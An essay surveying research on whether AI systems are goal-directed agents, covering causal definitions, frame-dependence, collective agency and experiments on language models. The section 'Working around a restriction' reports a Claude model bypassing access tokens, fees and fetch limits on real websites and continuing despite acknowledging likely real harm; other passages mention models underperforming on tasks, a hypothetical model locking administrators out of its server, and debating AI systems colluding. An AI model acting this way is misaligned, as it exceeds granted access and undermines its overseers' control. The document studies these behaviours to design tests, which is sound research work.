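A language model's parameters are normally frozen while people use it. But if a user asks for a heating schedule and mentions that the unit now cools the room instead of heating it, the model will write a different schedule. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, count this as adaptation. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and require an agent to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when those relations change in a way that maintains or improves its performance. A thermostat fails the last requirement. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after a failed grasp meets it, and so does a language model, which adapts by using the context of the conversation without changing its parameters.

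One objection is that a language model might be just a thermostat with more inputs. Its observations include the prompt, so its policy is a rule that maps prompts to replies, and that rule never changes.

This objection rules out too much. A thermostat could run its unit for a minute after installation, measure whether the room got warmer or colder, and set its switching rule to match. Its program would never change, yet it would still work if connected to a cooler instead of a heater. Any learner, probably including Mr Jones, follows one fixed rule if we count its whole history as input. The test should be whether the information a system has already received changes how it responds to later input. By that test, frozen parameters don't stop a language model from being an agent.

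The test is also easy to pass in a small way. Many thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool", and flipping it reverses the rule. Such a thermostat adapts to only one change, which its designers foresaw, whereas a language model adapts to many changes that nobody listed in advance. Whether a system is an agent within a conversation therefore depends partly on how many kinds of change it can handle.

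To show that a language model is an agent in this sense, an investigator has to establish that the model was informed of the change and that its response served a goal. Fortune (2025) reported a case that illustrates both requirements. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Engineers at the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of space, even when plenty remained. They then switched on a mode that allows a million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model worked normally again.

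The engineers never let the model use the extra space, so it must have been responding to how much space it appeared to have. That settles the matter of information. Whether the rushing served a goal is less clear. A short answer is better than one that breaks off halfway, so hurrying might have been a sensible way to finish the task. Or the model might have picked up a habit of wrapping up whenever a session got long. To tell these apart, the engineers could have left the apparent space small and told the model that a fresh copy would take over with full notes. Rushing would then gain nothing. If the model rushed anyway, it would be like the marble that keeps rolling towards the cheese after rolling has stopped making any difference. (Ward and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, which guaranteed an outcome in the prompt, worked on a similar principle.)

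### Fast and slow adaptation

In a 2023 forum post, MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They classify language models as Gregorian because the models learn from people both during training and from the prompt.

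An experimenter can measure how fast a system adapts by varying how long a change lasts. A change that lasts for one conversation can affect a language model's replies but not its parameters, while one that lasts for a whole training run can affect both. The first action after the change also helps show how the system adapts. If a model turns the correct way as soon as it is told about the reversed steering, it has used the information to plan, or done something that amounts to planning. If it turns the correct way only after two crashes, it has learned from experience.

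A system can adapt at several speeds, and its adaptation at different speeds can point to different goals. The first CoinRun program ignored the coin, but the second program's training showed that the first's training process would have responded if the coins had been placed elsewhere. So the training process was directed at coins, even though the finished program wasn't. Asking only whether "the system" is an agent would hide this difference, which is what a developer most needs to know.

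Speed is one of eight dimensions of agency in the 2023 post:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | How many options the system has | A thermostat can only set the heater |
| Influence | How much its choices affect | A model has more influence with millions of users than with only its developers |
| Speed of adaptation | How soon it responds to a change | A coat is faster than fur |
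| Effectiveness of adaptation | How well it does after the change | A mouse still finds most of the cheese on new ice |
| Robustness | Which changes in its surroundings it can handle | A thermostat copes with a cold night but not with a cooler |
| Retargetability | Which changes of goal it can handle | A language model can take on a new task from one sentence |
| Coherence | How similar the goals behind its different decisions are | A government builds a railway over decades |
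| Self-preservation | Whether it tries to keep itself going | A navigation system doesn't |

On this view, agency comes in degrees, and systems can rank differently on different dimensions. AlphaGo is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options. The post ranks a person above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, whereas the 2022 definition excludes the thermostat unless its designers are included.

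In a 2023 post, MacDermott and colleagues wrote that language agents, unlike governments, soon veered off course. Their example was AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model set its own next steps. That description of language agents is no longer fair. In late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task involves many decisions that have to serve the same end, so models have clearly become more coherent in the post's sense, at least when someone gives them a well-defined task. But finishing a long task also takes skill, so a system that fails may have had the goal but lacked the skill.

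### Unable or not trying?

Researchers have tried several ways of detecting goals in trained networks. In 2024, Xu and Rivera used classifiers. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, these classifiers learned from the activity inside networks trained on frequent or infrequent feedback. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues asked language models to stack toy blocks and scored each model on how fully it used its abilities.

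In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings vary, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For blocks of 9.0 and 8.5 cm, single readings would put the two in the wrong order about a third of the time, while averages of sixteen readings would do so only about 5% of the time. So a model pursuing the tallest tower should measure each block repeatedly.

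The researchers tested each model on measuring alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Their formula treats the height of the simulated builder's tower as the best the model could do. With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random is 15 cm tall on average. If the simulated builder's tower reaches 17.3 cm and the real model's reaches 16.8 cm (invented figures), the score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or 0.78.

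A second task gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. A third task also had the model build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an unrelated Wikipedia passage would interrupt it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings exceeded the 10 cm limit and so had to be wrong, though the model may not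 have had access to this limit.

The task that includes building shows how the score differs from success. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well in it as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task, but no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower.

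Everitt and colleagues checked whether longer text explained the drop in performance and found that it didn't. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

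It may be wrong to say that a model that measures once and moves on is "not trying". Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Such a model could be pursuing that goal quite well while neglecting the tower. The tests are also old by the field's standards. The researchers tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because these often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

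The tests also don't directly check what Kenton and colleagues ask for, since nobody changed what the model's actions would achieve. Such a test would be easy to add. If the researchers told a model that the readings were now exact, one reading per block would be enough. If they doubled the noise, a model trying to build a tall tower should take more. A model that took one reading however noisy the readings were would be following a habit.

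### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues came closer to such a test in a February 2026 study. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model with public parameters. The model sees a grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. Across 300 grids, its share of optimal moves ranged from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a preferred direction.

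In one set of runs, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. In another, the researchers removed the door and left the key:

| Grid | Runs in which the model picked up the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door and key | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Two equally short paths, no key | – | 75.5% |

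Removing the door makes the key useless, and the model's input shows that the door is gone. With the same parameters in both sets of runs, the model picked up the key every time when it was useful and in about one run in six when it wasn't. We would expect this pattern if the model picked up keys in order to reach the goal, and it is probably the best evidence here that a frozen language model can adapt as Kenton and colleagues require.

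In the grid without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This bias may also explain why it favoured the path with the key when both paths were equally good, although it might have preferred that path anyway.

The association suggests another explanation for the main result. The model might be following a fixed rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door", much as a thermostat follows a fixed rule for its switch. Telling the model that the key now locks an open door would be a sharper test. An agent that wants to reach the goal should then avoid the key, just as a thermostat together with its designers would adapt if a cooler replaced the heater.

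Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. Before the model began to reason about its move, the probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even in the largest grids, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Across grids, an average of 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on the map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

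There are two reasons to be cautious about that 58%. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would also count as correct on a map with the goal in a random place. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than they matched the reconstructed map, so if the model steers by an internal map, the probes must be recovering a poor copy of it. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they required the probes to give a single position for the goal when the model's estimate was spread over several squares. Allowing several candidate positions improved the match, but it was bound to, since more moves count as correct when there are more candidates.

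Arghal and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to alter the map by replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points where they had used probes to decode the map, had no effect. The model's activity therefore contains information about the goal, but nobody has yet shown that its moves depend on that information in the form the probes decoded.

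### Which goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that research of this kind can't measure an objective property, and that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They apply their doubts about the mouse to a language model that blocks administrators' access to the server it runs on, asking what counts as wanting to block access and how strong the want has to be. They also doubt that looking inside a system will help, because a goal may be partly outside it. For example, a mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only of something yellow.

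They also base their doubt on a study by El-Gaby and colleagues of mice that learned structured tasks. The mice's brain cells tracked their progress through the task, and the mice didn't need a separate representation of the goal. If trained networks work like this, probes for a stored goal will find nothing even in a system that reliably reaches one. The maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered don't answer this objection, because they show where the goal square is but not whether reaching it is the model's goal.

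The causal account has a reasonable answer to which goal a system has. Each of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about what exactly the mouse wants can be tested with an experiment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that similar goals lead to behaviour that differs in systematic ways. For example, two people who want to run the Boston marathon both go on practice runs, but one who also wants to avoid injury lengthens them gradually. No finite set of experiments would distinguish every pair of goals, but an administrator whose access was blocked by a model needs to know only a few things, such as whether the model would still block access if doing so no longer helped with its task.

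The same reasoning applies to the mouse that sees only yellow. If it runs to a piece of yellow wax, it was seeking something yellow. If the wax is never edible and the mouse stops pursuing yellow things after a week, then the mouse together with its learning was seeking food. Both descriptions are right, but the first applies to how the mouse adapts from moment to moment and the second to how it adapts over a week.

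Rajcic and Søgaard are less opposed to measurement than their main claim suggests. They accept that it can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose putting AI systems into realistic simulations and observing how behaviour changes under different constraints, without first deciding what the goal is. This is quite close to what an experimenter does under the causal account. They concede that a simulation may soon be out of date because the ways people use language models keep changing.

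### Working around a restriction

A recent case shows what applying the causal account would require in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

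It is natural to say that Claude was determined to finish its task. But the same actions could come from a habit of trying another route whenever a request fails, whatever the request was for. Or Claude might have treated the restriction as a technical fault. To find out, researchers could build a copy of a restricted website, closed off from the internet, and run the same model on it many times while varying what a workaround would achieve:

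| What the researchers arrange | If workarounds serve the task | If they are a habit |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs data that only a workaround can reach | Works around | Works around |
| The same data is also in a file the model has already read | Doesn't | Works around |
| The task no longer needs the data | Doesn't | Works around |
| The model has learned that workarounds return an empty page | Doesn't | Works around |

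The restriction and its wording should stay the same, so that only the usefulness of the workaround changes. The researchers would compare rates rather than single runs, because even GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key it had no use for. If workarounds became rare whenever they stopped helping, the model would count as an agent with respect to its task, even though its parameters never changed.

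A separate comparison could test whether the model understands that the restriction means it isn't allowed in. Half the runs would include a plain statement that the site's owner doesn't permit access. If the workarounds stopped in those runs, misunderstanding would be a likely cause of the workarounds in the others. If they continued, the model was either willing to override the owner or unconvinced by the statement. Anthropic researchers made a similar comparison in another case, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. They edited a transcript to make it clearer that a model wasn't in a simulation, and the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on.

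These experiments test the finished model, so they wouldn't show whether its training had favoured workarounds. To find that out, a developer would have to train a second model in the same way, but without ever rewarding it for getting past a restriction, and see whether the tendency disappeared. Outsiders with access to the model could run the experiments on the copied website, but only a company that trains such models could afford to train the second one.

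## Does the answer depend on how the system is described?

On the causal account, a thermostat counts as an agent only if the description of it takes in the people who designed it. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method works like this in general. What counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables somebody has put in the model, and they call a choice of variables a frame. Their example is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct:

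blueprint → thermometer → correct reading

Three people could model this chain with different variables and get different answers from Algorithms 1 and 2:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

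A thermometer can look like a decision or a goal, depending on which variables the model includes. Its designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the model leaves out the blueprint, it shows only that a new scale leads to a new thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the decision. If the model leaves out the readings, the designer seems to change the blueprint just to produce a certain thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the goal.

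These answers don't contradict one another, because the meaning of "the thermometer's mechanism" depends on whether the model includes the blueprint. If it does, the phrase means the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same when the scale changes. Otherwise, it means the mix of thermometers the factory produces, which does change.

In general, if a model omits a goal, the direct causes of that goal look like goals, and if it omits a decision, the direct effects of that decision look like decisions. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse on the ice, the mouse's position looks like its goal. Similarly, a tester who recorded whether an AI system got past a restriction, but not whether it finished its task, could mistake getting past the restriction for the system's goal.

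Omitting variables moves the labels along a real chain of causes, but it doesn't turn just anything into an agent. A rock that happened to block a pipe will stay the same size when the pipe gets wider, whatever else we put in the model. Suppose instead that a plumber had chosen a rock to fit the pipe. A model with only the rock's size and the flow of water would label the size a decision, which is reasonable, since the plumber made one. The two rocks could be identical, but the plumber would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so experiments would still show the plumber's influence even though the model leaves the plumber out.

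### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that under every definition of agency, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how it is described. They start from a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues. In Abel and colleagues' version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each property requires an observer to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and that these four choices together make up a reference frame.

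Abel and colleagues use the term "individuality" for the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a program processes its observations with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang that the best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

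They concede that some readers will see this as merely a choice of which system to ask about, and that view seems right. Questions about a person and about a person with a stick can have different answers without either answer being subjective.

A boundary also doesn't determine which side the agent is on. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as anything that turns a history of actions and observations into a probability for each possible next action, and an environment as anything that does the same for each possible next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. By this definition, the icy floor could be an agent that observes the mouse's step and responds by determining where the mouse ends up. The causal test distinguishes the two, because the mouse changes its policy if the floor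 starts to respond differently, while the floor stays just as slippery however the mouse responds to it.

The source of an action is also hard to identify. When a wrecking ball knocks a wall over, falling isn't really something the wall does, because the energy came from the ball. But a bird flapping its wings does seem to be the source of the flapping. Abel and colleagues turn to Kenton and colleagues' method to draw this distinction in a causal model, and point out that its result depends on the choice of variables. They claim that in some cases the method finds an agent under one plausible choice and none under another. The thermometer doesn't quite show this, since all three modellers find an agent and disagree only about where it is. The mouse that MacDermott and colleagues used against the method is a better example, because the algorithms find an agent or no agent depending on which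 variables the modeller labels as mechanisms.

The most familiar difficulty is that any behaviour fits some goal. We could say, for example, that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us make predictions. MEG has the same problem, because it leaves the investigator to choose which variables a goal may depend on.

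Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The objection that a language model is just a thermostat with more inputs relies on the same ambiguity, since we could count any new output as adapting, or only a new rule for producing outputs.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame, since it requires all four properties. But they claim only that some, many or nearly all systems, depending on the property, have it in one frame and lack it in another, which doesn't show that every system's status as an agent varies. A commuter who takes the ferry after hearing that the bridge is closed may well be an agent in every frame that anyone has a reason to use. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they mention one way to choose, which is to follow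 Dennett and prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most. They leave comparing such principles and formally proving their main claim to later work.

### Does fixing the variables settle it?

Tom Everitt had already replied to a similar objection to the causal account from a reader, who argued that something has to divide the world into parts before anyone can talk about causes. Everitt agreed that the variables form a frame, but said that each variable must come with a way to measure it and a way to set it. Once people agree on those, he said, the causal facts are objective, because anyone who sets the same variables and measures the same results will find the same probabilities.

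The reader then imagined a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube is on the lawn. Someone paints the cube with a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but not to the sprinkler's sensor, so the grass dies. Everitt answered that the person and the sensor were measuring different variables under the same name. He added that words in any language can cause this kind of mismatch, and that checking the sensor usually resolves it. He allowed that it might become a real problem with superintelligent systems.

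This reply makes the thermometer example less troubling. The three modellers give different labels, but they would agree on the result of any experiment one of them proposed, as long as they agreed on what the experimenter should do.

It can be hard to agree on which actions count as setting a variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine a conversation between Omar, who has measured two related quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia objects that he must have set A as well. He then tries another action that makes B equal 5 without affecting A, and she takes this as proof that she was right. But she accepts an action as "setting B" only if it doesn't affect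 A, so her prediction could never have failed.

They prove that under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the original observations passes every experiment. They also prove that any way of matching real actions to interventions is circular like hers if it has four properties that each seem reasonable. They work out five non-circular alternatives, each of which must give up at least one of the four properties.

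The rock shows how this affects agency. To test whether it is an agent, someone has to widen the pipe. Suppose they replace that stretch of pipe, including the rock, with a wider stretch containing a bigger rock. The rock's size has now changed with the pipe's width, as an agent's choice would. We would object that they changed the rock too, and they could answer that this procedure is what they mean by widening the pipe. But if we reject every procedure that leaves a rock of a different size, we guarantee that the rock fails the test.

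Someone who believes the mouse is an agent can make the opposite mistake. The causal test requires the mouse to find out about the change, so if the mouse keeps going right after the cheese has moved left, the believer can always say it hasn't noticed. If the believer accepts only a change of direction as evidence that the mouse has noticed, no experiment can count against its agency. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding beforehand what will count as evidence, for example that the mouse has visited both squares twenty times since the cheese moved.

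So Everitt's reply moves the choice from whether something is an agent to which actions count as setting which variables. That is still progress, because people can write down a procedure before the experiment and others can repeat it. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald suggest that successful science often relies on such restrictions, which researchers take from protocols, conventions and background knowledge without stating them.

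The reply doesn't settle which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues advise, for example, covering all the values a variable could take and never including two variables when the value of one could rule out a value of the other by logic alone, but this leaves many choices of variables open. The question somebody wants to answer narrows the choice. A developer deciding whether to release a finished AI system should leave the training process out of the model, because training is over, while one deciding whether to train another system in the same way should include it.

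### One agent or two?

Frames can also differ in how much detail they use to describe a system, and this can change how many agents there are. Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the mouse on the ice is simulated and works this way. The critic predicts a 70% chance of cheese for going right and 30% for going left, so the actor goes right.

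Kenton and colleagues give each part its own utility. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², so it does best when its prediction is accurate. Neither part is trying to get the cheese. If engineers move the cheese to the left but hold the critic's predictions at 70% and 30%, the actor keeps going right. The critic would update its predictions if they let it, but only to make them accurate. But if they move the cheese and let both parts adapt, the program goes left and usually gets the cheese, so as a whole it behaves as if it wanted cheese.

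This puzzle matters because people use influence diagrams to check what a system will try to control. According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano raised it in 2019 as a reason to doubt such checks. In an apparently reasonable diagram with the critic as the only agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world or its reward, which is wrong in practice. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms correct the diagram by finding two agents. The researchers also drew a coarser diagram with only the action, the state of the world and the reward, which gives the intuitive answer that the system tries to influence both the world and its reward. But they didn't explain what justifies using the coarser diagram.

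In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues provide the explanation, using causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that gives the same answers about interventions as a more detailed one. Their version, a mechanised abstraction, applies to models that include mechanisms. The modeller has to specify:

- which detailed variables each simple variable stands for (no detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, but some can be left out)
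- how to translate the values of those variables
- how to translate changes to their mechanisms

The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if we can translate before or after making a change and get the same result. In symbols, for every change y that has a translation ω(y),

τ(outcome of y in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(y) in the simple model,

where τ translates values and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probabilities. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every change that we could make to a mechanism in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one.

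The simple model of the simulated mouse keeps the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese, and leaves out the critic and both utilities. If the engineers move most of the cheese to the left, the critic's predictions in the detailed model swap to 30% and 70%, and the actor goes left. In the simple model, a single mouse that wants cheese also goes left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of the mechanisms they share, and that the choice in the simple model is always the best one for getting the reward. It is therefore correct to describe the program either as two agents, neither of which wants the reward, or as one agent that does.

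The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right as soon as anything changes. A critic that is still learning, or that somebody has tampered with, could send the actor away from the cheese, and the simple model has no variable that would explain why. An engineer can use the simple model to predict what the program will do once it has fully adapted to a new world, but needs the detailed model to predict what happens when the critic is wrong.

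### When the whole can't be an agent

People who worry about groups of AI systems want to know when a group can't become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' result about groups whose parts never adapt is a first step towards an answer. The result concerns non-trivial agents, which respond rationally to some utility function and, given the same observations, behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

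This definition is easy to satisfy. Even the marble that rolls towards heavy cheese satisfies it if we assign the marble a utility function that values all outcomes equally. The definition is therefore more useful for showing that something isn't an agent than for showing that it is.

Stated in full, the result is that a variable in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

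1. The simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one.
2. Every part that the variable stands for has an independent mechanism, meaning that its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
3. The simple model doesn't blur what the variable responds to. Two different sets of detailed inputs never translate into the same simple ones.

To see why, suppose the group did respond to some change in the simple model. By the first condition, we could make a matching change in the detailed model, and the group would have to respond there too. But it can't respond there, because none of its parts ever changes its rule.

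The third condition is easy to overlook. For example, a hall might have a thermostat in each of two corners, each of which turns on its own heater below 20 °C. If both corners are at 19 °C, both heaters run. If one corner is at 17 °C and the other at 21 °C, only one heater runs, although the average is the same. If the simple model records only the average, and somebody opens a door that makes one corner colder than the other, the pair will appear to have adopted a new policy for 19 °C, although neither thermostat has changed.

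In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum summary, Zachary Kenton guessed that using coarser variables could change the number of agents, as in the actor-critic case, but not whether there are any. Jørgensen and colleagues' result supports half of this, since under their conditions a group of parts that never adapt can't become an agent in the coarser model. But merging variables can still remove every agent. If we merge them all into one, that variable has nothing to respond to, so the model no longer contains an agent.

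### Five countries and a thousand citizens

People often speak of a country as wanting something. Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to study when treating a country this way predicts its behavior well. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from pollution in their own country, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world total. They then made pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how all five countries would vote.

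The simple model replaces the citizens with five players, one per country, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes, and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline was to predict that pollution would stay where it was before anybody's preferences changed. They tried three voting rules:

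- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: citizens report their preferences, payments make it worth their while to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility.
- Median voting: the country adopts the middle one of the levels its citizens vote for.
- Random dictator: a citizen drawn at random decides for the whole country.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
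|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is a check on the method, because the answer was known in advance. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so each country is an agent of the kind the simple model describes. The remaining 5% of the error must come from imperfect training. Median voting is more informative, because the median vote may not follow a utility function of this kind.

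Still, the test is easier to pass than it looks, because for any five levels of pollution, some set of country preferences would produce exactly those levels. The network could therefore match almost any voting rule that turns preferences into pollution in a regular way, including one that gave citizens the opposite of what they asked for. Much of the improvement over the baseline may show only that the network learned how preferences affect pollution. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating the countries as agents. Or the researchers could translate each country's preferences from those of its own citizens alone, so that the simple model would have to predict how each country reacts to the others. They place no general restrictions on translations because they think the right restrictions depend on the context, but some seem to be needed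 here.

Under a random dictator, each country counts as an agent in any single vote, because it does exactly what suits its dictator, given what the other dictators do. But the next draw will probably choose a different dictator, so the country has no lasting goal, and no fixed set of country preferences could predict the result.

### Is a team of AI systems one agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly concerned that several fairly simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. Their approach gives investigators a specific question to test: whether a model that treats the systems as a single agent predicts how they will respond when somebody changes their circumstances.

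Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a team one agent. Suppose two systems each choose between plans A and B, and both get 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would choose B for both. But two separate systems can get stuck on A, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed two-agent model has two stable outcomes and the simple one-agent model has one, so the simple model isn't a faithful abstraction. Algorithm 2 would still merge the pair, because they share a utility.

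The answer changes if each system chooses as though it moved first and the other then adapted. Both then pick B, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether a team is one agent can depend on how its members reason about one another. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI systems may deal with copies of themselves or be able to read each other's parameters, which could make unusual forms of reasoning more important for them than for people.

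The result about independent mechanisms might be useful for debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. If the debaters formed a single agent with some other aim, their arguments would no longer be a check on each other. The result could in principle rule this out, but it applies most clearly to parts that never adapt. Language models can change how they respond when told that circumstances have changed, so they meet the second condition only if the modeller treats the whole conversation as an input to one fixed rule. Under the third condition, the modeller then can't simplify the conversation very much.

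Jørgensen and colleagues suggest these uses for language models but don't test them. Their models also cover only agents that have settled into stable behaviour, which excludes systems that are still learning and whose strategies may cycle without ever settling. Applying the definition to systems that make mistakes would require approximate versions of it, and how best to measure the approximation is still an open question.

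Some experiments on teams of language models use a different kind of test. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups play a game in which each member names a number and the total has to match a hidden target. The members can't see one another's numbers or the size of the group, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to settle into different roles. In trial runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%.

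In the main experiments, some groups of ten got only plain instructions, some also got a personality for each member, and some got personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl measured how much information about the group's next move was in the members' numbers taken together but not in the numbers taken separately. He then shuffled the records to see whether the pattern depended on the members' identities or on their moving in step. With plain instructions, the groups' behaviour was linked over time but poorly coordinated. Personalities gave the members stable differences, but those differences complemented each other in a way that served the goal only when the members also had to think about the others.

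Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so the experiment shows that the instructions changed how the groups coordinated. But the measure is of how well present numbers predict later ones, and a group could score well on it without adapting to a change in what its numbers do. To get closer to the causal test, an experimenter could double one member's number before adding up the total, and tell the whole group. If the ten models formed one agent, treating them as a single player who sets all ten numbers should predict the new totals better than treating them as ten separate players.

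## Do systems that pass these tests act for reasons?

Mr Jones's reason for watering his lawn is that he wants green grass and thinks water will produce it. The rock that blocks the pipe has no reason for being the size it is. Kenton and colleagues built their definition on this contrast, but they test whether a system adapts, and a system might adapt without having reasons. Philosophers of action have spent decades studying what it takes to act for a reason, and their hardest cases are useful for checking the formal definitions.

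### Reasons as causes

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were sure that reasons couldn't be causes. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they held that even if Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision doesn't cause him to kneel. Donald Davidson overturned that consensus in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, his work laid the groundwork for today's standard theory of action.

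For Davidson, an action is something a person does intentionally under at least one description. Someone who flips a switch may also turn on a light, illuminate a room and alert a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The person wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, which explains why they flipped it. That desire and belief don't explain why they alerted the prowler, because they didn't know anyone was there.

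Davidson calls this combination of attitudes a primary reason. It consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind (a want, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He claims that the primary reason causes the action. Without that claim, we couldn't distinguish the reasons people have from the reasons they act on. Suppose Mr Jones wants a green lawn and also enjoys soaking his neighbour's washing. Both attitudes make sense of turning on the sprinkler, but perhaps only one of them caused him to do it. An experimenter could find out by persuading the neighbour to dry the washing indoors. If Mr Jones then stopped watering, his desire for a green lawn wasn't enough by itself to make him water it.

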